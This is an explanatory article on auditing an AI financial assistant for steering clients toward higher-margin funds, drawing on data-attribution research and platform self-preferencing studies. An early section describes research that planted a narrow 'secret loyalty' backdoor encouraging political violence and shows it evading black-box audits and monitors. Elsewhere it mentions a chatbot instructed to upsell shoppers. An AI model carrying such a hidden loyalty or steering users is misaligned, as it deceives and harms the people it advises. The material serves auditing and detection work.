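Measured leakage is a lower bound, since a better classifier might find information that a weaker one missed. It also doesn't show whether advisers favor higher- or lower-margin products, so the auditor has to check that separately. A classifier could guess margin perfectly even if advisers always chose the lower-margin product. *DPA* (2024) tries to fill this gap, among others, with a new measure.

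### Reading the records one at a time

A language model can check training records far faster than people can, and it catches problems fairly well when individual records are visibly bad. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one particular politician. The models did this only when the user already held certain extreme views. Questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician they favored.

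The researchers also tested whether a monitor could find the planted conversations in the training data. They mixed these conversations with ordinary chats at three levels of dilution, drew 100 random transcripts from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. Precision is the share of transcripts rated 5 that were planted.

| Planted share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, planted | Precision | Trained model showed the behavior |
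|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 55.5% |

The last column shows that dilution did little to weaken the behavior in test conversations designed to trigger it. Precision fell because there were fewer planted transcripts to find. The number the monitor caught dropped from five to one, while it raised two false alarms in every sample. These counts are tiny, so the percentages are rough. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when the flagged transcript encourages terrorism.

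Revenue-correlated data is harder to catch this way because each record can look proper. If an adviser describes Fund A accurately and recommends it, a monitor that sees only that conversation has no basis for rating it above 1. A monitor that also had the product list and fees could flag that Fund B was cheaper. But when both products suit the client, each record is defensible, and the bias lies only in how often advisers chose the one that paid them more.

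The auditor therefore has to count how often the model recommends each product. In a random sample of 100 comparable conversations about two equally suitable products, a model with no preference would recommend each about 50 times, with a standard error of 5. A count of 70 for one product would be strong evidence of a preference. A true share of 55% would be much harder to detect, because the sample would need about 400 conversations for that gap to equal two standard errors.

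Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF that does this sort of counting, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the pattern in advance. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each request in the training data and ten of each response. Given a bad answer from the trained model, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions and counts which kinds of request they came from. For the unwanted computer code, 831 of the 1,000 came from requests in formal, elaborate language. In the firm's data, a similar count might show that recommendations of Fund A came mostly from clients who never mentioned fees.

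*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

### Dropping, reweighting or relabeling

After finding suspect records, the auditor can drop them, change how much they count in training, or replace their recommendations with better ones. These repairs produce different models. The table shows each repair applied to the 10,000 records, including the 2,000 from salaried advisers, for a model that learns by copying recommendations.

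| Repair | Share of recommendations for Fund A after retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the commissioned advisers' records | 40% | Loses 8,000 conversations |
| Reweight so that both funds count equally | 50% | Leaves half of clients in the worse fund |
| Relabel each record with the fund that returned more after fees | 0% | Needs reliable data on outcomes |

Dropping records also removes anything else the model could have learned from them, such as how to explain taxes clearly. Reweighting keeps every conversation but doesn't teach the model to give good advice. Here each Fund A record would count 3/7 as much as a Fund B record, so the model would learn to recommend the two funds equally often. Only relabeling would train it to prefer the cheaper fund. The firm would have to rewrite the adviser's explanation as well as the fund's name, or the explanation would credit Fund B with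 features it doesn't have.

Relabeling also worked better in experiments on other behaviors. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of training examples that seemed to matter most, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Rewriting moved the behavior in the intended direction, while deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Reweighting might have a larger effect for the firm than it did in these experiments, since it would apply to all 10,000 records.

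Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a test with less artificial data. During training on 378,000 pairs of answers, the open model OLMo 2 started to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Removing the 30,000 most suspect pairs and retraining cut the behavior by 63%. Swapping which answer counted as better in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in math performance. Twenty different models wrote the answers, and removing the four worst sources cut the behavior by 84%. If the same holds for sales records, excluding the worst advisers could work better than judging conversations one by one.

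Adding counterexamples to the training data can also help. After Tulu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, it also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues reduced this error either by removing those examples or by adding questions with true claims. The firm could similarly add conversations in which an adviser recommends Fund B.

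### Why one retrained model is not enough

To compare the original and retrained models, the auditor gives both the same set of cases. None should appear in the training data, and in some the more expensive product should be the right choice. The auditor should record the probability of each recommendation, because a model set to give its most likely answer would still name Fund A every time if retraining lowered that fund's probability from 70% to 55%.

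Two training runs on identical data produce different models. Training shuffles the records and updates the model after each batch, so the order affects the result. When a firm trains adapters, some of the added weights also start from random values. To account for this variation, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained twelve models for every version of their data, using four random starting points and three orderings. Luo and colleagues instead kept the order the same in every run, which removes one source of variation but doesn't show whether the result holds for other orders.

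Suppose four models trained on the firm's original data recommend Fund A in 66, 69, 72 and 75% of the test cases, and four trained without the suspect records do so in 58, 63, 65 and 70%. Someone who trained only one model of each kind might compare 66% with 70% and conclude that removing the records had made the model recommend Fund A more often. The averages are 70.5% and 64%, but the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so even four runs of each leave some doubt. Twelve runs of each, with the same spread, would reduce the standard error to below 2 points.

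The auditor also needs a control group of models trained with the same number of records removed at random. Otherwise, a change could come from having less data.

### Estimating a record's influence

Retraining a large model dozens of times is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate what each record contributes. An influence function predicts how a chosen behavior would change if one record counted slightly more in training. For the assistant, the behavior φ could be the log-probability of recommending Fund A minus that of recommending Fund B, averaged over the test cases. The influence of a record z is then

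influence(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

θ is all the numbers in the model, and ℓ is the training loss on the record. Each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes as each number in the model changes. Training on a record moves the model against the gradient of that record's loss. H measures how much each movement would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and the formula uses it to calculate how far the model would move. Multiplying by the gradient of φ gives the predicted change in the preference for Fund A, so a positive score means that the record pushes the model toward Fund A. For a model with 8 billion numbers, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

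Paulo and colleagues checked such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the highest-influence fifth lowered it to 40%, and removing the lowest-influence fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores were clearly informative, but most of the problem remained because even the low-influence examples were bad advice. The firm's records could similarly contain thousands of near-identical recommendations of Fund A that each contribute a little.

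The scores also depend on the auditor's choices. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the kind of corrupted example that scored highest depended on the definition of the behavior and the estimator. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. A firm auditing itself should therefore commit to a definition and a method before it sees any scores.

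### Comparing records with an internal direction

A cheaper approach uses the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step of processing. Researchers collect answers that show some trait and answers that don't, and subtract the average activity for one group from the average for the other. The result is a direction that tends to go with the trait. The 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* did this for traits such as sycophancy, then used the directions to screen training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as

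score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the direction, x is the request, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give before training, and a is the internal activity for each. A high score means that the training answer would pull the model toward the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this catches problems that ordinary content filters miss.

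For the assistant, the auditor could compute v from answers that recommend the firm's own funds and answers that recommend outside ones. A record would score high if the adviser recommended Fund A where the base model would have suggested Fund B. It would score high even if the firm's fund was the better choice, so the auditor would still need the suitability benchmark.

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the score above took 142, and a simpler version that leaves out y′ took 57. They then used the simpler version to keep only the safest 5% of a real set of assistant conversations. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for "evil" behavior, compared with 2.3 for the other model. The quick methods became unreliable when the training data looked very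 different from the behavior in question, for example when mistakes in math problems made a model more malicious.

Some researchers try to predict how a dataset will change a model's behavior before training the model on it. Of this work, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) comes closest to product preferences. It uses harmless-looking datasets designed to make a model favor pandas, New York City, the UK or Ronald Reagan. The method averages the model's internal activity over a dataset, then adds that average to the model's activity as it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", without training it on the dataset. The predicted preferences shifted much more with these datasets than with ordinary ones.

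Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model inspect each dataset and combined its ratings with other information, such as how often each kind of failure had appeared in earlier training runs. Their forecaster scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.65 for leading models that were only prompted. Using the forecaster to filter data often reduced misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

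### When removing records changes nothing

Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that even the best attempts to find and remove the training examples responsible for a behavior usually failed. They trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including influence functions and an AI judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For almost every behavior except refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the dataset did not make the model say it less often.

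The same methods did work on a problem planted in the training data. When half of 12,000 examples were risky financial advice, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half that an AI judge picked reduced this to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the stubborn behaviors were already present in the model before this training, which only brought them out. As evidence, training on coding problems alone produced all seven behaviors except refusal, though some were weaker. A commenter on their post tried to reproduce one of their measurements of the untrained model and got 69% instead of 29%, so at least one of the changes they attribute to training may be smaller than it looked.

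If the assistant still recommends Fund A after the firm drops the commissioned advisers' records, those records may not be the cause, or the remaining ones may reflect the same preference. The coding experiment suggests that the firm could tell which by fine-tuning the base model only on conversations that involve no choice of product, such as password resets and address changes. If that model also recommends Fund A about 70% of the time, the preference probably didn't come from the advisers' recommendations.

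## Testing recommendation records for unexplained favor

An auditor who can't retrain the assistant can still study records of its past recommendations. Economists have developed two tests for such records, mostly to find out whether online platforms favor their own products, a practice known as self-preferencing. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from doing this in their rankings.

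For each conversation, the auditor needs the products the assistant could have offered, the one it recommended (or the order in which it listed them), each product's margin, and what later happened to the client. The margins have to come from the firm's accounts, since the assistant never received them. Without the products the assistant passed over, the auditor has nothing to compare the recommended ones with.

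Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, describe two tests. The "conditioning on observables" test, or observables test, checks whether a system recommends some products more strongly than others of similar quality. The outcome test checks whether those products do worse afterward than others that the system recommended equally strongly.

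### Comparing products of similar quality

For a ranked list, the observables test fits this equation to the records:

rank = λ · X + α · price + ψ · own + error

Rank is the product's place in the list, with 1 at the top. X stands for the quality measures the researcher has, such as star ratings, and λ for the weight on each. α is the effect of price, and "own" is 1 for the platform's own products and 0 for all others. The error covers everything else that affects rank. If ψ is −4, the platform's products sit four places higher than other products with the same price and quality measures, and the researcher interprets that gap as bias.

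An assistant that names one product needs a slightly different version, with margin in place of ownership:

recommended = a + b · margin + c · quality + error

"Recommended" is 1 if the assistant recommended the product to that client and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a, and c is the effect of quality. The auditor wants to estimate b, the extra chance of a recommendation that goes with a higher margin.

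Suppose the assistant had 1,000 chances to recommend a high-margin product and 1,000 to recommend a low-margin one. Margin is 1 for high-margin products and 0 for low-margin ones. Quality is 1 if the product meets the client's stated needs and 0 if it doesn't.

| Product | Chances to recommend it | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|
| High margin, meets the client's needs | 800 | 70% |
| High margin, doesn't meet them | 200 | 30% |
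| Low margin, meets the client's needs | 400 | 60% |
| Low margin, doesn't meet them | 600 | 20% |

Without the quality term, b is 0.26, because the assistant recommended high-margin products 62% of the time and low-margin ones 36% of the time. An honest assistant would also show a gap, since the high-margin products met clients' needs twice as often. With the quality term, b falls to 0.10. The assistant recommended high-margin products 10 percentage points more often than low-margin ones, both among products that met the client's needs and among those that didn't.

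Clients' stated needs account for 16 of the 26 points and leave 10 unexplained. Those 10 points could be due to steering, or the high-margin products could be better in some way that nobody measured, such as faster help when something goes wrong. If b had dropped to zero, stated needs would explain the whole gap, provided that the operator did not influence the quality measure.

An audit for steering should treat price only as a cost to the user. Reimers and Waldfogel instead call a ranking biased only if it falls short of the best available balance between what consumers gain and what sellers gain. By that definition, a platform can rank expensive products higher because they bring sellers more revenue and still be unbiased. If the firm's margin rises with price, a separate price term in the equation will pick up some of the effect of steering, so it's safer to include price in the measure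 of suitability.

### Quality that nobody measured

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets in which a platform knew two facts about each product's appeal and the researcher knew only one. The platform's own products had an average rank of 14 out of 50 both when the platform was strongly biased and when it was unbiased but its products were better in the way the researcher couldn't see.

Across all the simulations, the observables test gave the right answer 78% of the time, but when there was no bias, it was right only 13% of the time. The 13% is partly due to the simulations' design, since hidden quality was related to ownership in six of the seven settings. Real platforms may be less extreme in this respect, but a researcher can't check this from the same data.

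*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) ran the observables test on real searches. A browser extension installed by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's own brands appeared 6.16 places higher than other products. Accounting for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search reduced the gap to 3.84 places. For comparison, sponsored products appeared 6.55 places higher than unsponsored ones.

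The researchers also checked whether shoppers' liking for familiar names could explain the higher ranking. They flagged 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Heinz, but these ranked less than one place higher than other products, a difference that could easily be chance. The Amazon figure hardly changed. The researchers note that they couldn't see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and that this data might justify the higher ranking.

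### Quality measures that steering has already changed

Data on clicks and purchases might have made the test worse. When a system favors a product, its sales, clicks and reviews all rise because of exposure bias. Economists call such variables bad controls because including them removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

Suppose every product in the invented table suits clients equally well, and "quality" now records whether the product is a bestseller. Past steering has made bestsellers of 80% of the high-margin products and 40% of the low-margin ones. The arithmetic is the same and b is still 0.10, but the whole 26-point gap now comes from steering. The test treats 16 points of it as justified because more of the high-margin products are bestsellers.

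Promotion can greatly affect such measures. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* estimates that adding a song to Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist with 18.5 million followers at the time, raised its streams by almost 20 million. If a test used streams to measure quality, nearly any song on the playlist would appear to deserve its place.

This problem complicates the main study that found almost no self-preferencing. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) followed about 5,500 products on Amazon's German, French and British sites from May 2020 to January 2021. It measured each product's visibility by combining its rankings across a million search terms, with more weight on popular searches and high rankings. It left out paid placements.

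They first looked at products that Amazon and other sellers took turns supplying. Seven of eight samples showed no statistically significant increase in a product's visibility when Amazon was the default seller. In the eighth, French bestsellers, the increase was 4.9%. They then compared Amazon Basics, the company's own brand, with similar store-brand products from other sellers. Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50% less visible than their characteristics seemed to warrant.

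Those characteristics included each product's sales and number of reviews. Amazon Basics products were on average only about 10% less visible than their rivals, but they sold better and had about 4.5 times as many reviews. Most of the apparent penalty therefore comes from assuming that products with such strong sales and reviews should rank far higher. Some of those sales probably came from earlier promotion, since Amazon Basics had 2.9 times as much visibility as its rivals in sponsored results. Still, the simple averages show no sign that Amazon favored the brand in its unpaid results.

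Jürgensmeier and Skiera had a reason to include sales. Amazon's published ranking factors include how often people buy an item, and a competition regulator may only want to know whether Amazon applies the same rule to everyone. An auditor looking for learned steering can't accept that rule, because the assistant would have learned to steer from past sales. The auditor should instead use facts that recommendations can't change, such as fees, guarantees and withdrawal terms, or the suitability benchmark.

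### Comparing what happens afterward

The outcome test compares how well products sell, so it doesn't require a measure of their quality. If a platform ranks products by how well it expects them to sell, products it gives the same rank should sell about equally well. Researchers had already used this reasoning to study policing, bail and hiring. In hiring, for example, if women do better in a job than men who got the same score when they applied, the scoring was biased against women.

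For ranked products, the equation is

ln(sales) = μᵣ + β · ln(price) + θ · own + error

The natural logarithm, ln, turns differences into proportions. μᵣ is a separate baseline for each rank r, so the test compares only products at the same rank. β is the effect of price. If θ is negative, the platform's own products sell less than others at the same rank, which suggests that the platform ranked them too high.

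In simulations by Reimers and Waldfogel, this test was right 98% of the time. But both the simulations and the test rely on the assumption that a prominent position raises sales by the same proportion whoever owns the product. The test would fail if, for example, shoppers trusted the platform's own brand more when they saw it at the top.

They also tried both tests on Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal page, which lists about 50 discounted e-books in order. Over 76 days in 2022, books published by Amazon had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other books. The observables test put the unearned advantage at 5.2 positions. In the outcome test, Amazon's books sold 50% fewer copies than others in the same position, which was equivalent to an advantage of 42.9 positions, almost the whole length of the list. The sales figures are estimates based on bestseller rankings, and they may not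 separate purchases from subscription borrowing. Nearly all of Amazon's own books were available by subscription, so the 42.9 figure is quite uncertain.

The two tests gave opposite results for Spotify. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) studied the weekly New Music Friday playlists, on which Spotify's staff rank new songs, using 14,747 top-20 entries from 26 countries in 2017. An observables test, which used artists' past streams and musical features such as tempo, suggested that staff ranked independent-label songs about one place too low. The outcome test suggested that staff ranked them about two places too high, because they were streamed less than major-label songs in the same place.

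The outcome test is more convincing here because staff can recognize a likely hit from qualities that tempo and past streams don't capture, and major-label songs may have more of them. Later promotion could still distort the result, because songs that do well get added to bigger playlists and then do better still. To limit this, Aguiar and colleagues repeated the test using only first-week streams and got nearly identical results.

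*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) is a larger study, covering about 520,000 new songs on playlists run by Spotify, the major labels and others. Independent music probably costs Spotify less, so favoring it would raise the company's margin. The outcome test again found that Spotify's playlists favored independent songs, but this kind of test can detect favor without showing the reason for it. On playlists run by neither Spotify nor the major labels, the gap was about twice as large, even though those operators don't share Spotify's cost motive. Many of them are independent labels, which have their own motive. The 2021 study also found some favor toward music by women, which has no obvious financial explanation.

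In this case, extra promotion would hide some of the bias, because it raises the streams of independent songs and so makes their high placement look more deserved. Aguiar and colleagues note that the true favor is therefore probably larger than their estimate.

### Averages can hide the borderline cases

The outcome test can also fail because it compares averages. A system that favors a product sets a lower standard for recommending it, which affects the clients who only just meet that standard. Their worse results can be hidden in the average by the good results of clients who were always going to benefit.

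Suppose an assistant recommends a retirement plan only when it expects the client to gain enough from it. The firm's own plan and an outside plan suit different kinds of clients, and for each plan, half of the recommendations are clear cases.

| Plan | Gain in clear cases | Gain in borderline cases | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own plan | $300 | $20 | $160 |
| The outside plan | $200 | $100 | $150 |

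The firm's plan does slightly better on average, so a test that compares averages would not detect favor toward it. But the assistant recommended the firm's plan to people who gained only $20, while everyone who got the outside plan gained at least $100.

Averages can also make the firm's plan look favored when it isn't. If the bar were $100 for both plans, but the clear cases for the firm's plan gained only $120, its average would be $110.

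Ranked lists reduce this problem, because a product in fifth place should be slightly worse than the fourth and slightly better than the sixth. First place is an exception, since a worldwide hit and a modest one can both be ranked first. On Spotify's new-music lists, the gap between major and independent labels appeared throughout the top 20, so a few superstars at the top are unlikely to explain it.

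When an assistant names only one product, the records don't show how it ranked the others. The auditor could instead run each saved conversation 50 times and count how often the assistant recommends each fund. In borderline conversations, where the recommendations split about evenly, chance largely determined which fund the client originally got, provided the assistant picks its answers partly at random, as many do. Among these clients, those who got the firm's fund should then be much like those who got the other one, so the auditor can attribute a difference in their results to the funds. This won't work if the operator has set the assistant to always give its most likely answer.

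Random variation of this kind makes an outcome test much stronger. Expedia, a travel site, released data on 399,342 hotel searches, including 121,545 in which it had listed the hotels in random order. Reimers and Waldfogel used those searches to separate the effect of a hotel's position in the results from its appeal, and found only a small bias against chain hotels. Haupt (2026) argues in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* that outcome tests make the right comparison when researchers can estimate what would have happened under a different ranking, for example by randomizing what people see.

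### Outcomes from the user's side

Most of these studies measure success by sales or streams, which can give the wrong answer for an assistant that learned from sales. In the firm's 10,000 records, clients bought Fund A more readily than Fund B, so an outcome test on purchases would indicate that advisers should have recommended Fund A more often. The same test on returns after fees would show that Fund A's clients earned about 0.8 percentage points less each year than Fund B's.

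The outcome therefore has to measure how well the client did. Returns after fees are the best choice for investments, but they are noisy unless the funds hold the same shares. If the gap between two similar funds typically varies by 5 points from year to year, an auditor would need about 156 years of data for an average difference of 0.8 points to equal two standard errors. In practice, the auditor would pool many pairs of funds or compare the funds' fees directly.

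Refunds and complaints arrive sooner, but they depend on the client noticing a problem, which is unlikely with Fund A. The operator also influences these figures, for instance by making its own products harder to return.

Later switching is more informative for funds. If many clients leave Fund A for a cheaper fund within two years, they probably wish they had chosen the cheaper one first. However, taxes and exit fees keep some clients from switching. Clients who ask about fees are also more likely to hear about Fund B and to monitor their accounts afterward, so the auditor should compare clients who asked similar questions. Higher rates of refunds, complaints or switching among Fund A's clients would be good evidence of steering, but equal rates would be weak evidence against it.

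### Why the marketplace studies disagree

The largest study of Amazon's search results found much more favor than the other two. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) collected 8.2 million search listings from 22 of Amazon's national sites between mid-2023 and March 2024. Amazon's own brands ranked 24 places higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and delivery terms. The table compares this with the other results.

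| Study | What it compared | Observables test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | Same product, sold by Amazon or another seller | Favor in 1 of 8 samples | No favor |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | Amazon Basics and similar store brands | Amazon 46–50% less visible | No favor |
| Farronato and colleagues | Amazon brands and other search results | Amazon 3.84 places higher | Not run |
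| Waldfogel | Amazon brands and other search results | Amazon 24 places higher | Not run |
| Reimers and Waldfogel | Amazon's e-books and other publishers' | Amazon 5.2 places too high | Amazon 42.9 places too high |
| Aguiar and colleagues | Independent and major-label songs | Independents about 1 place too low | Independents about 2 places too high |

The studies of Amazon's brands probably disagree partly because they compared those brands with different products. Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared each Amazon Basics product with up to five close substitutes and kept only products that already sold reasonably well. The other two studies of Amazon's search results compared its brands with everything else that appeared, including products that hardly anyone buys, and neither adjusted for sales. The studies also cover different countries and years, and Amazon may have changed its ranking in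 between.

Waldfogel has the best evidence that hidden quality isn't the whole explanation. In September 2023 the European Commission named Amazon as a platform that the Digital Markets Act would cover. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from around 30 places to around 20, while other major brands didn't move. The appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so roughly ten of the 30 places probably came from the way Amazon ranked them. The remaining 20 could still come from either favor or quality.

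When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, its rank worsened by only about two places. Most of the overall change came from a shift in which Amazon products appeared at all. An auditor of the investment firm should likewise check which funds the assistant ever mentions, as well as how often it picks each one.

The firm's own history may contain similar breaks. If it cut the commission on Fund A in March, an assistant with an instruction to favor whatever pays most would change its advice in March. One that had learned its preference from old sales would probably carry on until the firm retrained it on newer records. (An auditor can also create such a break on purpose, by changing the facts about a product.)

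Favor doesn't always harm users. In a later field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay hid Amazon's brands from shoppers (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, 2025). People chose similar products and didn't spend more time searching, but the researchers estimate that removing the brands lowered consumer welfare by 5.5%, because some shoppers preferred them. Moving the brands further down the results didn't make shoppers better off either. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

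That result depends on judging welfare by what people choose. This is reasonable for paper towels, which shoppers have used before and can easily compare. But a client who accepts Fund A has usually never heard of Fund B, so the choice is weak evidence of which fund serves them better.

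## Changing product facts while holding the user's need fixed

An auditor who has only past records must guess about qualities that nobody measured. If the auditor can send the assistant new requests, a counterfactual audit can avoid much of this guesswork. It changes one fact about a product or about what the firm earns, keeps everything else the same, and compares the answers. If changing only a fund's name changes the recommendation, the fund's unmeasured qualities can't be the reason, because it is still the same fund.

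An auditor of the investment firm's assistant could write 400 client requests, each with an age, a sum of money and a goal. Each request comes with a short catalog that lists the available funds, their issuers, their fees and the indexes they follow. The auditor copies each case, changes one fact in the copy, and sends the two versions to the assistant in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other. The assistant has to name a single fund, so that a simple script can read the answer. Both conversations use the system prompt, model version and settings that real clients get.

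The client stays the same within each pair. Changing the client's age or wealth instead would make it a paired-user test. The auditor also depends less on the suitability benchmark than in the tests on past records, because renaming a fund doesn't change which fund suits the client best.

### Four facts to change

| What the auditor changes | If the recommendation changes | If it stays the same |
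|---|---|---|
| The stated margin or sponsorship | The model responds to an incentive it can see | The model ignores that incentive but may still favor a name |
| The fund's name or issuer | The name has an effect of its own | Any preference rests on something else, such as the fee |
| The fund's fee or other merits | The model takes the client's interest into account | The model overlooks the merits, or favor outweighs them |
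| The whole fund, replaced by an invented one with a known margin | Favor that follows the margin points to an objective | Any favor was probably tied to products in the records |

To change the stated margin, the auditor adds a line to the catalog saying that the firm keeps $70 a year from a $10,000 holding in Fund A and $5 from one in Fund B. A second version of the catalog swaps the amounts. Both versions need the line because any mention of the firm's earnings could prompt the assistant to sell. An assistant that learned to favor Fund A by name will recommend it equally often in both versions, but an unbiased assistant will too. The auditor therefore also has to test names.

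In a name swap, Fund A's facts appear under Fund B's name, and Fund B's under Fund A's. The choice of cases affects the result. If the two funds are identical, even a slight preference for one name can decide every case, as it did in Chu and Hou's skincare test. If one fund is far better, its merits can decide every case and hide the effect of the name. In another of their experiments, the models chose the real brand only 1.7 to 4.6% of the time when it had worse specifications than an invented one.

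The auditor needs cases where either answer is plausible. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), an audit of AI travel agents, kept only trips near the point where a simulated traveler would switch between accepting and rejecting. The result describes these borderline cases, and the effect among all clients is probably smaller.

The issuer and product code should move with the name, or the assistant could still recognize Fund A by its code. Advertising copy should stay where it is, because if it moved with the name, the auditor could easily mistake its effect for a bias toward the firm. When Chu and Hou added claims of scientific evidence to an invented brand's description, the invented brand beat the real one in 73% of trials, up from about 4%.

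An auditor can vary the fees to measure the assistant's favoritism in dollars. Suppose the assistant picks Fund A in 70% of cases when both funds charge 0.10%. The auditor raises Fund A's fee in small steps until the assistant picks each fund half the time. If that happens at 0.35%, Fund A's name offsets a fee gap of 0.25 percentage points, or $25 a year on $10,000.

Models also make mistakes unrelated to favoring the operator's products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop in which AI agents chose among eight products. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating a tenth of a star higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 71.7%. The models made fewer errors when the price or rating gap was larger.

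The auditor can separate such mistakes from favoritism by making each fund the better choice in half of the cases and comparing the model's error rates in the two halves.

### Invented funds with known margins

An invented fund has no sales history, so the assistant can't have learned from the firm's records to favor it by name. Suppose an auditor invents four funds that are equally good for the client, and varies who issues each one and how much the firm keeps from a $10,000 holding. The assistant chooses between each invented fund and the same outside fund, which is just as good for the client and pays the firm nothing. The table shows how often three imaginary assistants would recommend the invented fund.

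| Invented fund | Habit tied to the name "Fund A" | Favors whatever the firm issues | Favors whatever pays the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, firm keeps $60 a year | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| In-house, firm keeps nothing | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Outside, firm keeps $60 a year | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Outside, firm keeps nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two middle rows are the useful ones because issuer and margin conflict there, which lets the auditor distinguish a broad preference for the firm's products from an objective of earning higher margins.

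If the catalog states profit margins, an assistant that merely acts on hints from its operator will behave like one that learned from sales data to favor more profitable products. The auditor can check this by giving the base model the same catalog. If the base model favors high-margin products just as strongly, fine-tuning didn't create the tendency.

A harder version of the test replaces the amounts with facts from which the assistant could work them out, such as an agreement under which the outside issuer shares its fees with the firm. An assistant that favored that issuer's fund would have connected the agreement to the firm's income. This would be better evidence of an objective, because a habit tied to a name couldn't explain the choice. A negative result would be weaker evidence than in the version that states the amounts, because the assistant may have missed the connection.

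### Ordinary brand familiarity

A model can favor expensive brands before any operator has trained it. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports the shopping experiment that ProMarket described. The researchers gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some people used ordinary online search. The others took advice from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

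Chatbot users spent more than searchers, and the difference was largest with the version built to steer, averaging more than a euro. The products they bought had no better ratings than those the searchers bought. Chatbot users also reported less trust than searchers and found the task harder, so greater trust doesn't explain the extra spending. Zac and Gal point to slightly warmer language and to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often charge more.

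Ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality, so the chatbots may not have chosen badly. But ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to increase spending, and their makers had no stake in the experiment's sales.

The auditor therefore repeats the name swaps on the base model. This must be the model the firm started from, because results vary widely between models. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand the smallest rating advantage they tested, it beat the real brand in 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

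The base model also needs the assistant's system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models given different identities associated various companies with the word "good". The models preferred whichever company went with their assigned identity, even when that identity was Kingo, an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI. A base model told it is the firm's assistant might likewise favor the firm's funds. If only the fine-tuned model got that prompt, the auditor would wrongly blame the sales records for that preference.

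Fine-tuning could also make the assistant rely more on familiar names in general. To check for this, the auditor repeats the swaps with a fund from an outside company that is about as well known as the firm but pays the firm nothing. The invented figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often a fund wins under each name than under Fund B's name.

| Name | Fine-tuned assistant | Base model | Added by fine-tuning |
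|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own fund | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Comparable outside fund | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The difference of differences is

(6 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 4 points

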